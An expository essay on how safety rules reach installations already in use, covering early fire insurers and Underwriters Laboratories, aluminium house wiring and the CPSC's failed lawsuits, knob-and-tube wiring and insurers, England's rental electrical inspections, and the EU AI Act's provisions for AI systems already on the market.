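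About half the products passed. A manufacturer whose product failed could consult the standard, make changes, often minor, and submit it again. But the pass rate is a poor guide to the quality of what was on sale, because a company making bad sockets had little reason to submit them.

Testing a sample also shows little about units made later, so in 1906 the laboratory introduced a certification label, which showed that a product had passed its tests and that its manufacture was inspected. Inspectors checked the first lot of goods against a handbook written for that product and then visited the factory regularly. The laboratory also retested products at least once a year. By the early 1920s its inspectors worked out of 68 cities and visited thousands of factories. The laboratory issued 50 million labels in 1915, and by 1923 it was issuing that many every month.

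The National Board helped to pay for the laboratory until 1917. After that the laboratory relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. Its main safeguard was that manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed. This removed the direct reward for passing a particular product, though a laboratory may still hesitate to offend a customer who sends it work every year. The National Board worried instead that manufacturers would involve it in their lawsuits over test results. It had already had trouble over wire and fire hose.

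Later evidence could also overturn the laboratory's judgment of what was safe. According to its authorised history, the laboratory and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos held back fires but turned out to be deadly to people who inhaled it, so later owners had to deal with a hazard that builders had installed for safety.

### Why owners went along

Owners accepted the insurers' terms because being uninsured was worse. A fire could destroy a mill in a night, and lenders who held the mill as collateral wanted it insured. By 1900 the factory mutuals alone insured about $1 billion of property.

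Insurers also had enough fires to learn from. Atkinson went through nearly thirty years of his company's records and found that a large number of fires had started with broken lanterns, and then that not one safe lantern was in use in the mills. He also divided the insured properties into ten classes. In one, losses had consumed more than 60 percent of the premiums, and in another only 10 percent. The company raised its rates and demanded better protection where losses were heavy. Even so, Atkinson thought that only three of the ten classes had enough properties to establish a reliable rate, since one large fire could distort the average for years. (Insurers who are now deciding whether to cover or exclude AI have a much shorter record to work from.)

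Local boards of fire underwriters commonly set prices together, so an owner who tried a second insurer was likely to face the same rules and much the same premium. If companies had set prices separately, an owner charged extra for bad wiring could have switched insurers, and competition could have undone the wiring rules.

Insurers had less leverage outside the large mills. Atkinson would not offer mutual insurance in crowded city districts, because a careful owner there might have a dangerous neighbour whom nobody could control. The mutuals could afford to inspect a cotton mill every quarter, but a small house brought in far less premium, and repeated inspections of its wiring would have cost an insurer much more relative to that income.

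### Wiring already in the walls

Insurers could force changes to old buildings, and sprinklers are the best evidence. In 1878 and 1879 Atkinson's company cancelled a large amount of insurance on properties that it could not bring up to standard. From 1880 Atkinson pressed the mutuals to make automatic sprinklers a condition of cover, although two of his colleagues flatly opposed them. More than half the installation work was finished in ten years and all of it in twenty. The retrofit was also fairly cheap. Atkinson put the average cost at about 1 percent of the property's value, whereas the owner of the Bowery lodging house faced a bill of 30 percent.

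The success looks complete partly because any mill that lost its insurance also dropped out of the total. Twenty years was also slow for an insurer that inspected regularly and could cancel policies. One owner had renewed a policy on condition that sprinklers be installed throughout the premises, but the mills burned down six weeks before the work was due to finish, causing the largest single loss the mutuals had ever had. Other owners complied only for show, hanging up cheap and often worthless fire hose to satisfy the inspectors.

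There is very little evidence that insurers did the same for wiring. Atkinson describes the bare arc-light wires and the rules that followed, but not how many mills took those wires down. The company's good record afterwards suggests that many did so, though sprinklers may also have put out electrical fires while they were small. In 1897 the mutuals wrote that the new code hardly changed what they already required in factories, so by then they may not have had much old wiring left to correct, though only among their own members.

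Insurers kept track of electrical fires. EC&M's *The 1900s (1901-1909)* reprints cases from the National Board's quarterly reports for 1903 and 1904, including one in which the flash from an open fuse ignited dust in a stable. Insurers could learn from such reports which defects were dangerous, but not how many buildings still had them. We would want figures for old installations that insurers re-inspected, surcharged or condemned before calling the campaign a retrofit of wiring, but period sources contain almost none.

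Officials did recognise old installations as a separate problem. The federal Bureau of Standards, now NIST, published a guide to a different set of rules, the National Electrical Safety Code. The guide has sections on inspecting existing power stations and lines. One covers "nonstandard methods" of reducing the hazards of existing construction, which suggests that inspectors did not always insist on full compliance.

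Some of the 1897 rules could apply to old equipment because they governed how people used it. A generating station had to keep a competent man on duty while the machines ran and remove oily waste every day. If it had no instrument that continuously detected current leaking to earth, it was supposed to test its circuits at least daily. The owner of a station built in 1885 could start following these rules immediately, without replacing any wiring.

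Labels covered only new goods. Switches and lamp sockets wear out, so labelled ones would have replaced many of the old ones, but wire behind plaster can stay as long as the wall does. By 1923 a family could buy a labelled electric iron and run it from wiring that nobody had inspected since the 1890s. The iron was safer than an untested one, but it put a new load on the old wire.

Insurers had never seen some of that wiring. Brophy told the 1896 conference about installers in Boston who did electrical work for less than it cost to do properly. They never notified the insurers or the city's inspector, and they did their best to hide their work. Insurers much later began refusing to cover homes because of old wiring, but in Brophy's day, wiring plastered into a wall might go undiscovered until it caused a fire.

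## Aluminium wiring in two million American homes

In the mid-1960s copper became scarce and expensive, and American builders began wiring houses with aluminium instead, but kept using outlets, switches and methods designed for copper. By 1973 about two million homes had aluminium wiring, and some of the connections were overheating inside the walls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency set up under a 1972 law to deal with dangerous household goods, tried to make manufacturers repair these homes but failed. By 2003 probably no more than one in twenty of the homes had received the repair it recommended.

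### How a connection overheats

Aluminium conducts electricity well, and power companies had long used it for their lines. The trouble is at the joints. In a house, branch circuits run from a panel of fuses or circuit breakers to the outlets, switches and lights. At each outlet, an electrician strips the end of the wire and clamps the bare metal under a screw.

Carl Duncan, an expert on electrical fires, explained to a jury in 1980 why aluminium does badly under that screw. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, summarised his testimony in *In re Beverly Hills Fire Litigation* (1982). Aluminium wire has to be thicker than copper to carry the same current, but the screws stayed small, so little of the metal touched them. The wire also nicks and breaks more easily. In air, it forms an oxide film that, unlike the film on copper, does not conduct. Under pressure, the metal slowly flows out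 from beneath the screw, which engineers call creep. This loosens the joint and exposes fresh metal to the air, so more oxide forms.

All of this raises the joint's resistance, so current flowing through it produces more heat. The wire expands as it warms and shrinks as it cools, which loosens the joint further. The damage builds up over five to ten years, according to the lawyers who called Duncan.

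A circuit breaker doesn't protect against a bad joint, because it trips when the current is too high and a bad joint slightly reduces the current. Suppose a heater with a resistance of 12 ohms draws 10 amperes on a 120-volt circuit with a 15-ampere breaker. If a decayed joint adds half an ohm, the current falls to 9.6 amperes. The heat in the joint equals the current squared times the joint's resistance, or about 46 watts, which is roughly the power of a soldering iron, concentrated around one screw inches from a wooden stud.

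A heater can keep working while the connection that powers it overheats. CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), a guide for homeowners, lists warning signs such as hot cover plates and flickering lights, but warns that failing connections seldom produce signs that are easy to detect. In April 1974, an overheated connection at a wall outlet in Hampton Bays, New York, started a fire that killed two people.

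### What "55 times more likely" means

The most widely quoted statistic on aluminium wiring comes from a national survey by the Franklin Research Institute for the CPSC. Homes built before 1972 and wired with aluminium were 55 times more likely than copper-wired homes to have at least one outlet connection in "Fire Hazard Conditions". A connection met that description if the outlet's cover-plate screws reached 149°C, the outlet gave off sparks, or material around it had charred.

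This is not a fire rate. A hot screw may never ignite anything, and a ratio does not show how many homes were in danger. If one copper-wired home in 5,000 had such an outlet, for instance, the figure for aluminium would be about one in 90. The survey may also have missed dangerous homes, because it covered only outlets, and splices and directly wired appliances can fail too. It produced no information on homes built after 1972. That gap matters, since old-style aluminium products stayed on sale after manufacturers improved them that year, according to a leaflet for insurance agents by Karen O'Connor Corrigan. (The leaflet also gives the survey result as "55%", which turns an enormous difference into a modest one.)

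Figures on actual fires are rarer. A fire report from Orange County, California, attributed 99 house fires between 1975 and 1982 to faulty wiring, and 88 of them involved aluminium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$340,000 Paid in Suit That Blamed Wiring for Fatal Fire*. County officials did not know how many homes had aluminium wiring, so they could not calculate a fire rate for those homes.

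### From hearings to a lawsuit

The CPSC began investigating in 1973 and held four days of hearings in Washington and Los Angeles in March and April 1974. That June, the CPSC (1974) advised owners who needed new outlets or switches to buy a type marked CO/ALR, made for aluminium. In existing outlet boxes, it did not generally recommend "pigtailing", which means joining a short copper wire to the end of the aluminium one and connecting the copper to the outlet. It later changed its advice on both CO/ALR devices and pigtailing.

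After a newspaper article that summer, 404 people in the New York area called the CPSC in under three weeks, and 179 of them described hazards such as scorched walls or melted insulation. People who had smelled burning were more likely to call. By November 1975 the agency had reports of more than 165 failures, and it invited proposals for a federal safety standard.

A standard for new products would not repair old houses. The D.C. Circuit's *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (1979) notes that Underwriters Laboratories adopted new standards for aluminium wire in 1970 and for the devices connected to it in 1972. Those standards left existing homes as they were. The CPSC turned to section 12 of its founding act for these homes, which allowed it to ask a court to declare a product an imminent hazard and order its recall, repair, replacement or refund.

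In October 1977 the CPSC sued 26 manufacturers, 16 that had made wire and 10 that had made outlets, switches and similar devices. It wanted them to warn the public at once and then repair the homes permanently. The agency told a congressional subcommittee that as many as 1.5 to 2 million homes might need the work, and that "primary responsibility" for it lay with industry.

### Is the wiring in a house a consumer product?

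The manufacturers' main defence was that the CPSC had no authority over wiring. The agency could regulate consumer products, which the act defined as articles produced or distributed for sale to consumers, or for their use, in places such as homes and schools. Kaiser Aluminum, a wire maker, had sued in January 1976 to stop the agency publishing warnings. A federal judge in Delaware ruled in Kaiser's favour that March, and the CPSC took two years to get the ruling reversed.

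In the Third Circuit's *Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical Corp. v. U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978), Kaiser argued that its wire was an industrial building material. The company sold it to wholesalers, who sold it to electrical contractors, who enclosed it in walls. The judges answered that residents use the wire whenever they turn on a switch. They added that if products built into a house were exempt from regulation, furnaces and water heaters would be exempt too.

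So aluminium wire was a consumer product. That let the CPSC investigate it, publish warnings and set standards, but it did not settle whether the agency could demand repairs. In January 1979 the D.C. Circuit explained that the CPSC could investigate or make rules about any danger "associated with" a consumer product, but could seek repairs under section 12 only if the dangerous thing was itself a consumer product. The agency argued that the danger came from the combination of wire, devices and electricians' workmanship, not from a defect in any one part, so the court had to ask whether the whole wiring system was a consumer product.

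The CPSC's case was weak on this point because Congress had kept housing out of the act, and nearly everyone acquires a wiring system by buying or renting a home. The system would count as a consumer product only if consumers customarily bought it separately, as they might if they managed the building of their own house and hired an electrician. Judge Leventhal thought this unlikely, but he sent the case back so the lower court could check whether the agency had looked into it.

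The judges also worried about how far the agency's argument would extend its authority, since local governments already regulated building. At the hearing they asked its lawyer to name one part of a house that the CPSC could not regulate. The lawyer suggested a length of timber, and then a brick that had never crossed a state line.

The judges said in a footnote that an electrician who wired a house was a manufacturer of its wiring system, because the act counted assembling a product as manufacturing it. They left open whether the companies that made the parts were also manufacturers of the system. This made things worse for the CPSC, which had sued 26 parts makers and no electricians.

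The CPSC lost. A federal court ruled that it had no authority over branch circuit wiring systems, according to the Los Angeles Times, which does not give the date of the ruling or the findings behind it. Section 12 remained law, but the agency has seldom used it. When the government invoked it in a 2026 case over another product, the law firm Buchalter noted in its *Product Liability Insider* (2026) that the agency had reportedly not done so since 1987.

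### The repairs and how many homes got them

The CPSC could still advise owners on repairs. Its 2011 guide lists three acceptable ones, the best of which is to rewire the house with copper. An electrician can disconnect the old aluminium and leave it inside the walls, but in many homes rewiring is impractical or "prohibitively expensive".

It is cheaper to keep the aluminium and repair every joint. In the COPALUM method, an electrician uses a power tool to crimp a metal sleeve around the aluminium wire and a short copper wire. The force can reach 10,000 pounds or more and in effect cold-welds the wires together. The electrician then connects the copper wire to the outlet. The same repair must be made at every switch, light, junction box and directly wired appliance in the house, and only people trained by the manufacturer may use the tool.

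The AlumiConn connector does a similar job with setscrews. Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who had tested aluminium wiring, endorsed it for owners who could not get or afford COPALUM, according to the CPSC's log of a meeting with agency staff, *Aluminum wiring repair methods and Federal Pacific Electric (FPE) Stab-lok circuit breakers* (2008). The CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2011) shows that the commissioners voted five to none to recognise it. The guide still ranks it second best because it was too new to have a long safety record.

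Both connectors are forms of pigtailing, which the agency had discouraged in 1974. The agency now calls the CO/ALR outlets it recommended then "at best, an incomplete repair", because some failed in laboratory tests on wire typical of existing homes. Families who followed the 1974 advice therefore paid for work that the agency no longer considers sufficient. The guide also rejects ordinary twist-on connectors, many of which overheated severely in tests. Some electricians recommend them because they cost much less than COPALUM, but a house full of them may be more dangerous than it was before the work.

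The guide gives no prices. Since no court had ordered the manufacturers to pay, owners had to pay for the work themselves. Many had never seen any sign of trouble, and they could avoid the expense that year by leaving the wiring as it was.

COPALUM also depended on one company, Tyco Electronics. In its announcement *May Is National Electrical Safety Month* (2003), the CPSC welcomed Tyco's agreement to keep offering the system until at least 2005. The agency accepted no other connector at the time, so if Tyco had stopped, owners would have had to install new copper circuits.

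The same announcement comes closest to giving a completion rate. COPALUM had been available for more than twenty years and had benefited "tens of thousands of consumers". If that means between 20,000 and 100,000 homes, the repair had reached 1 to 5 percent of the two million. The true share of homes made safe was somewhat higher, since some owners must have rewired with copper and demolition will have removed some houses from the total. But several consumers can live in one house, which would lower the estimate. Even if the true share was double the top of that range, 90 percent of the homes would still have had unsafe wiring.

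There does not seem to be a later count. In March 2010 a visitor named Peter Pollak asked CPSC staff whether they had data on completed repairs or continuing failures. Staff acknowledged that nobody had recently made a comprehensive review, according to the agency's log of the meeting, *Aluminum Wiring Repair Recommendations* (2010). Pollak suggested that more than thirty years of experience did not necessarily show aluminium to be more hazardous than copper. Staff agreed that failure rates varied between installations, but said nobody had given them technical data to refute the basic danger of an overheating joint. That is a fair answer about the physics, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many homes still needed repair, or how urgently.

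### The Beverly Hills Supper Club

Private lawsuits were another way to pressure the manufacturers. On 28 May 1977, five months before the CPSC sued, fire destroyed the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, and killed 165 people. The owners had only about $3 million in property and insurance. Lawyers for the victims sued many other companies, including makers of aluminium wire and outlets.

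They argued that an aluminium connection overheated at an outlet in a small side room, and that the fire then spread unseen inside the wall for an hour or more. The manufacturers blamed the copper wiring of a fountain pump, or the club's many violations of the fire code. They also disputed that the outlet was wired with aluminium.

Even if the lawyers were right about the cause, the fire had destroyed the evidence of who made the parts. *In Re Beverly Hills Fire Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, 1986) describes how they tried to hold companies liable without that evidence. Enterprise liability would have made the whole industry jointly responsible, while alternative liability would have required each company to prove that its product was not the cause. The trial judge rejected both because he did not think Kentucky law recognised them. He allowed only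 a claim of concerted action, for which the lawyers had to show that the companies had cooperated in the wrongdoing, not just that they had behaved alike or had each followed the same industry standard.

In February 1980 a jury took less than two hours to decide that aluminium wiring had not caused the fire. One juror later explained his vote in an anonymous letter to a newspaper. During the trial he had pulled about fifteen outlets from the walls of his own house, which he said had aluminium wiring, and found every screw tight after eleven years. He had told other jurors about this. The Sixth Circuit ordered a new trial because neither side had been able to question his experiment or check what kind of wire he had.

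In July 1985, the second jury found within an hour that aluminium wiring was a cause. Three days later, before the jurors were due to consider whether the manufacturers had acted together, the last defendant agreed to pay another $10 million, and no jury ever decided whether the industry was liable. Settlements from the retrial came to $14.15 million, on top of $4.5 million that an aluminium group had paid earlier.

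The settlements do not appear to have led to repairs in anyone's home. The judge's account describes payments to victims, their families and their lawyers, but none for rewiring. About eighteen months later, Stanley Chesley, the victims' lead lawyer, still called the wiring in older homes "a time bomb". He advised people to have an electrician check it every year, presumably at their own expense.

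Smaller cases put even less pressure on manufacturers. Carson Snipes, aged 22, died in a house fire in Yorba Linda, California, in 1983. The house may have contained as many as six brands of aluminium wire, so his family's lawyer sued every manufacturer he could find that had sold such wire in the state. When the Los Angeles Times reported on the case, two manufacturers had paid $20,000 each to settle, while an insurer had paid $300,000 on behalf of the house's owner. Chesley told the newspaper that most such fires only damaged property, and that insurers found it simpler to raise premiums than to pursue the industry.

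### Nobody with both the duty and the access

The manufacturers had the money and probably knew the most about the fault, but they had sold their products through wholesalers and could not tell which homes had them. Even if they owed a duty after the sale, they had no right to enter someone's house and open the outlets.

Electricians had installed the wiring in every one of these houses, and on the D.C. Circuit's reading of the act, they had also manufactured the wiring systems. But their work ended when the house was finished, and the CPSC would have had to trace many separate contractors. A Kentucky law could also protect them by barring suits against builders more than five years after completion, although the state's highest court had refused to apply it in at least one case. A joint that took five to ten years to fail might fail only after that deadline.

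Owners could call in an electrician at any time, but the CPSC could only advise them to do so, and many did not know they had a problem. Snipes's mother, Judith Christie, said she had not known aluminium wiring existed, and as a renter she could not have decided to rewire anyway. Local building officials might have acted instead, but in Orange County they had banned aluminium wiring only in new homes.

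The same division of responsibility could arise with AI when a vendor builds a product on a model downloaded from another company and sells it to an employer. Carmakers that correct driving software over a network are in a better position, because they keep access to the cars they have sold.

Two years before it sued, the CPSC had received one suggestion for placing the duty to act on the people who had access to the wiring. *Procedural Options to Reduce the Risk of Injury from Products Installed in Residences* (Stiefel, Hand and Corrigan, 1975) listed sixteen ways to deal with hazards built into homes. One was to seek new legislation, which might require owners to certify that a home met all safety standards before they sold it. The duty would then fall on the person who could open the walls, at a time when money was changing hands. Such legislation would have been politically difficult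 because more than 18,000 municipalities had authority over building codes and the federal government had no direct jurisdiction. The paper did not assess how well any of its options would work. A rule triggered by a sale works slowly, but even if only one in twenty homes sold each year, this one would have reached most homes within twenty years. COPALUM repairs, which were voluntary, reached at most 5 percent in slightly longer.

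## Old wiring in occupied homes: insurers' refusals and England's inspections

Wiring codes mostly don't apply to homes that are already occupied, but owners who never sell may still face safety requirements when they insure a house or rent it out. Many North American insurers refuse to cover homes with one old type of wiring, and since 2020 English law has required private landlords to pay for regular inspections and repairs.

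### Why a new code leaves old homes alone

A wiring code mainly governs new work, so when a new edition appears, electricians follow it on their next job but don't go back to earlier ones. Ontario's code "is not retroactive", according to *Knob and Tube Wiring*, a guide from the province's Electrical Safety Authority. The American code changes every three years, and if each edition applied to every home, owners could face a new bill each time for wiring that was lawful when they bought the home. Legislatures can impose such bills, as the Supreme Court confirmed when it upheld the sprinkler law for old lodging houses, but they may be reluctant to because homeowners vote.

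The American electrical code first required an earth connection on all household circuits in its 1962 edition, according to *Residential Electrical System Aging Research Project* (Dini, 2008). The owner of an older house with no earth wire could still replace a broken two-slot socket with another of the same kind.

The code has been just as lenient with knob-and-tube wiring, the earliest system in American homes. Its single insulated wires run separately through the house, held away from the wood by porcelain knobs and passing through beams inside porcelain tubes. Builders began to abandon it in the 1930s, and the code has not allowed it in new installations since the mid-1970s. But owners may keep what they have and even extend it, as Carson (2017) explains to home inspectors in *Knob-and-Tube Wiring*.

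New work usually triggers an upgrade. In places that enforce the code, an owner who remodels a kitchen needs a permit, and an inspector then checks the new circuits. Nobody checks them if the owner doesn't report the work or if the area has no inspector. Shelby County, Alabama, did not adopt the code until 1988, although some of its homes had electricity by the 1920s.

### Thirty old houses taken apart

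Whether it is safe to leave old wiring alone depends partly on how it ages. A CPSC study in the 1980s found that electrical fires were disproportionately common in homes more than 40 years old, but it did not establish whether age itself was the cause. In the early 2000s the agency took the question to the Fire Protection Research Foundation, which organised a study. Volunteers, mostly electrical inspectors, removed wiring and fittings from old houses and sent them to Underwriters Laboratories, where Dini worked. Most of the houses were about to be demolished, and a few were being remodelled. The plan was to collect from 100 houses, but the volunteers reached only 30, in ten states. Demolition crews often moved too quickly, and some owners worried about liability.

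The laboratory tested many of the parts still mounted and wired as they had been in the house.

| Part | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screw-in fuses | 44 | All blew within the permitted time |
| Circuit-breaker poles | 421 | 5 failed, all from outdoor enclosures |
| Sockets | 254 | 55 stayed cool enough as found; 53 ran too hot in every test |
| Ground-fault circuit interrupters | 23 | 5 did not work |

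A ground-fault circuit interrupter cuts the power when current leaks out of a circuit, for instance through a person. It was the newest safety device in the table and had the second-highest failure rate, after the sockets, so a retrofit can also wear out. Age mattered less for the sockets than one might expect, as about 19 percent of those in service for less than 50 years failed every heat test, compared with 26 percent of those aged roughly 50 to 75.

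To test knob-and-tube wire, the engineers wrapped foil around a short length and raised the voltage between the foil and the metal inside to 5,000 volts. In samples from three of the five houses with such wiring, the insulation broke down before reaching that level. The worst failed at 1,500 volts, still more than twelve times the voltage of an ordinary American household circuit. Rubber insulation, standard until the 1950s, often still performed well, but it had become brittle and could crack when bent. The plastic insulation that replaced it was in excellent condition after as much as 50 years.

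Dini traced most of the hazards to breaches of specific code rules, but he did not count how many faults came from age and how many from bad work. The laboratory found more than 25 kinds of breach, including wires twisted together without solder and extension cords used as permanent wiring. Some dated from the original construction, and others looked like the work of later owners.

The fuses show why testing parts is not enough. All 44 worked, but 34 were rated at 30 amperes, and most of the houses used these on wire meant for 15 or 20. The wire could overheat long before the fuse blew. In one house, somebody had bridged blown fuses with pennies. At least six houses had modern three-pin sockets with no earth wire behind them. This is arguably worse than keeping the old two-slot sockets, because a family would assume the new ones were earthed.

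Age and bad work are also hard to separate as causes of a fault. Brittle insulation may be harmless for decades if nobody touches it, then crack when an owner pulls the wire aside to add a light. The alteration causes the fault, but it might not have damaged newer wire.

Thirty houses are too few to estimate how common any fault is in American homes, and these were not typical. Nine came from Shelby County, and Dini thought the last occupants had probably neglected seven of the houses. Both would tend to make faults look more common than they are. The good results for old fuses, breakers and plastic-insulated wire are therefore more convincing, especially since some of the sponsors sell replacements.

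### Insurers and knob-and-tube wiring

Insurers have inspected wiring since the 1880s, but asking what kind of wiring an ordinary house has is cheaper. ESA warns that many insurers will not provide or renew cover for a home with knob-and-tube wiring, and that some require it to be replaced first. Owners therefore encounter these restrictions when they buy a house or renew a policy. Carson advises home inspectors to track local insurers' requirements so that they can warn clients. A buyer warned before the purchase can still ask the seller to rewire the house or lower the price.

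As with the New England mills, the threat works mainly because lenders want the property insured. A family with a mortgage has to pay for rewiring if every insurer it approaches refuses to cover the home.

Carson objects that many insurers do not understand knob-and-tube wiring and withdraw cover "simply because it is old". He does not consider it inherently dangerous, and ESA calls it safe if a licensed contractor maintains it properly. An inspection can often find the faults he describes: crumbling insulation, clumsy extensions, and old panels with a fuse on the neutral wire as well as the live one. If only the neutral fuse blows, the lights go out but the circuit stays live. The missing earth wire is no reason to rewire everything, because in many places an owner can fit a ground-fault interrupter on each circuit instead.

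Insurers can reasonably reply that homes with old wiring have more fires, whether or not age is the cause. The CPSC's study of older homes suggests that this is true, and Carson himself concedes that the older a wire is, the more likely somebody has overloaded it.

But the type of wiring is a crude guide to danger. One of the newest houses in Dini's study, built in Virginia in 1981, had modern cable throughout, but its main panel lacked a required earth connection, some cable was loose and a three-pin socket had no earth. An insurer that asked only about knob-and-tube wiring would have accepted this house, and might have turned away an older one that an electrician had just passed. Insurers would do better to accept an electrician's report on the actual wiring. ESA already recommends that owners get such an assessment, and they could pay for it themselves.

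Nobody seems to have counted how many homes insurers have refused, or how many of those the owners then rewired. It is also unclear who goes uninsured, but the most likely group is owners who cannot afford rewiring and have paid off their mortgages, since no lender requires them to insure. Dini suggests that people who cannot afford an upgrade may also use unsafe wiring to run modern appliances. If so, refusals leave some of the riskiest homes without cover, and their owners would bear the whole cost of a fire.

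### England's rules for rented homes

In 2016, 35 percent of privately rented homes in England dated from before 1919, compared with 21 percent of owner-occupied homes and 7 percent of social housing, according to the *English Housing Survey Stock condition, 2016*. In *Home Improvement*, the charity Electrical Safety First called for compulsory checks every five years. The government consulted on the idea in early 2018 and announced that July that it would go ahead, according to the IET, the professional body that helps publish Britain's wiring rules.

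The resulting regulations, *Electrical Safety Standards in the Private Rented Sector and Social Rented Sector* (2020), originally covered only private landlords. They came into force on 1 June 2020 and applied to new tenancies from 1 July that year and to existing ones from 1 April 2021. A landlord must have a qualified person inspect and test the wiring at least every five years, and must give the tenant a copy of the report. If the report requires repairs or further investigation, the landlord has 28 days to complete the work, or less if the inspector sets a shorter deadline.

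On paper this is a strict retrofit, because the regulations define the standard as the 2018 edition of the British wiring rules, even for a house built in 1905. In practice the inspector's grading determines which shortfalls the landlord must fix. The government's guidance, *Electrical safety standards in the private and social rented sectors* (2025), describes the grades. Code 1 means that danger is present, and code 2 that something is potentially dangerous. The landlord must act on either. Code 3 means that the inspector recommends an improvement, which the landlord may ignore. Old wiring can therefore stay if it falls short of the 2018 code but is safe enough to keep using.

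Local councils enforce the rules. If a council has reasonable grounds to believe that a landlord has failed to arrange an inspection or repairs, it must serve a notice giving the landlord 28 days to comply. If the landlord does nothing, the council can send its own electrician, provided the tenant agrees, and bill the landlord. When a report calls for urgent work, the council can arrange it without first serving that notice, after giving the tenant 48 hours' warning. It can also impose a penalty of up to £40,000, raised from £30,000. Unlike the American order that federal agencies fix risky AI or stop using it, the regulations do not make a landlord stop letting a home that fails its inspection.

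Compulsory inspections came later to social housing, even though an electrical fault had started the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In a 2022 government consultation, 97 percent of respondents supported them. The rules cover social tenancies granted after 1 December 2025. For older tenancies, they took effect on 1 May 2026, and landlords had to complete the first inspections before 1 November. Landlords must also check any appliances they supply. The change was smaller than it sounds because most social landlords already inspected at least every five years, according to the UK government's *Electrical safety in the Social Rented Sector*.

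Many social landlords are councils, which are unlikely to fine themselves. The guidance refers to the Regulator of Social Housing, which inspects large landlords, and says tenants can go to court or to an ombudsman.

### What the inspections achieved

In spring 2024, 94 percent of private landlords said that a qualified tester had checked the wiring for their most recent letting, up from 78 percent in 2018. If both figures are right, the share who skipped the check fell by nearly three quarters. But the 2024 figure is probably too high. The survey reached only landlords who had registered a tenant's deposit with an official scheme, as the law requires, and landlords who ignore that duty may well skip the wiring check too. By 2024, answering no also meant admitting to a breach of the law. The answers also don't show whether the wiring passed or whether anyone repaired it.

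There is no national count of faults. Electrical Safety First asked councils for their records from the first year of checks, and 98 councils reported a total of 6,863 faults, according to Landlord Today's *private rental properties now far safer says charity*. The charity, which had campaigned for the checks, called them a success and estimated that the total for England could be as high as 24,000. Even if each of those faults was in a different home, they would affect well under 1 percent of England's privately rented homes. A share that low is hard to believe for such old housing, so most faults probably never reached a council's records.

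The regulations help to explain why. A landlord must send the council a failed report only after completing the repairs, with written confirmation of the work. Otherwise the council sees a report only if it asks for one. A landlord who ignores a failed report, or never orders an inspection, sends nothing. So the 6,863 faults are better evidence of repairs than of how many dangerous homes remain.

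Tenants do not fill the gap. *English Housing Survey 2024 to 2025* (Popa, Ray and Matjuhhina, 2026) reports that among private renters who complained to their landlord or agent and were unhappy with the response, 94 percent took the matter no further, and only 4 percent went to the council's environmental health officer. Some renters considered complaining but decided against it because they feared retaliation.

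There is also no national total of penalties, and local figures are patchy. Wigan Council served 21 notices in 2023/24, 17 the next year and 27 the year after, but has no record of the number for the two years before 2023/24. In *Rouf v Breckland*, a tribunal cut the council's penalty on one landlord from £4,000 to £2,000 for each of 11 homes, or £22,000 in all. At £2,000 a home, a landlord might reasonably see the penalty as a business expense. Great Yarmouth Borough Council's 2026 scale sets a much higher starting point of £20,000 for landlords who fail to do repairs.

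The regulations may have prevented fires and shocks, but no published figures seem to show whether they did. Wiring was already improving before 2020. The share of all English homes with five modern safety features, among them plastic-insulated wiring and circuit breakers, rose from 40 percent in 2008 to 63 percent in 2018, according to *Stock Profile and Condition*. Measuring the effect of the rules would therefore require comparing rented homes with similar owner-occupied ones over the same years, not just comparing fires before and after 2020. The government does not have to publish its first review until just before November 2030, more than ten years after the rules began. In April 2026 the charity was still asking individual councils for counts of reports and dangerous faults, as Rushcliffe Borough Council's *Response 4001910* (2026) shows. A planned national database of landlords will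 record whether they comply, which should make it easier to find those who have never had an inspection.

### A policy renewal and a tenancy

An insurer has leverage over an owner because the policy expires, usually every year. It can refuse to renew without proving that the wiring is dangerous or going to court. But after it has dropped the owner, it has no further say over the house, and the family can go on using the old wiring.

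An English council has a harder task at the start, because it must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that a landlord has broken the rules before it can impose a penalty. But it can keep pressing the landlord for longer, because paying the penalty does not end the landlord's duty, and the council can impose another if the failure continues.

The regulations also avoid much of the problem that defeated the CPSC over aluminium wiring, where the manufacturers had no access to the homes and the owners had no duty to repair them. A landlord has that duty, collects rent that can pay for the work, and can usually arrange access. Some tenants refuse entry, and a landlord who has taken all reasonable steps is not in breach merely for declining to sue them, so those homes can lawfully go without an inspection.

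The English duty applies throughout a tenancy, not only when one begins. This matters because private tenancies in England have had no fixed term since 1 May 2026 and run until somebody ends them, as Popa and colleagues explain. If the law had required an inspection only at each new letting or renewal, a tenant who stayed for twenty years might have waited twenty years for one. The five-year limit applies however long the tenant stays, and the starting date for existing tenancies extended it to people who had moved in before 2020.

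The scheme does not cover owner-occupied homes, although only 60 percent of them had all five safety features in 2018, compared with 62 percent of private rentals and nearly three quarters of social housing. A landlord can leave the scheme by moving into the house or selling it to someone who will live there. If the worst landlords did that, the completion rate for rented homes would rise without any rewiring.

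## The EU AI Act and systems already on the market

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, exempts some existing AI systems until somebody alters them, sets deadlines for others and bans a few uses.

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers or grading students. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider has to manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and ensure that it is accurate and robust. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements in a formal check called a conformity assessment.

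None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start.

### What Article 111 exempts

Article 111 of the Act covers AI released before the rules began. Its amended text exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date, unless the system's design later changes significantly. The exemption has no end date for private users, but it doesn't cover banned practices.

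Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them, but those used by banks have no such deadline.

Providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, have separate duties, mainly about documentation and copyright. For models released before 2 August 2025, they must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The older dates below come from the pre-amendment versions of *Article 111* and *Article 113*.

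| Rule | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin for systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
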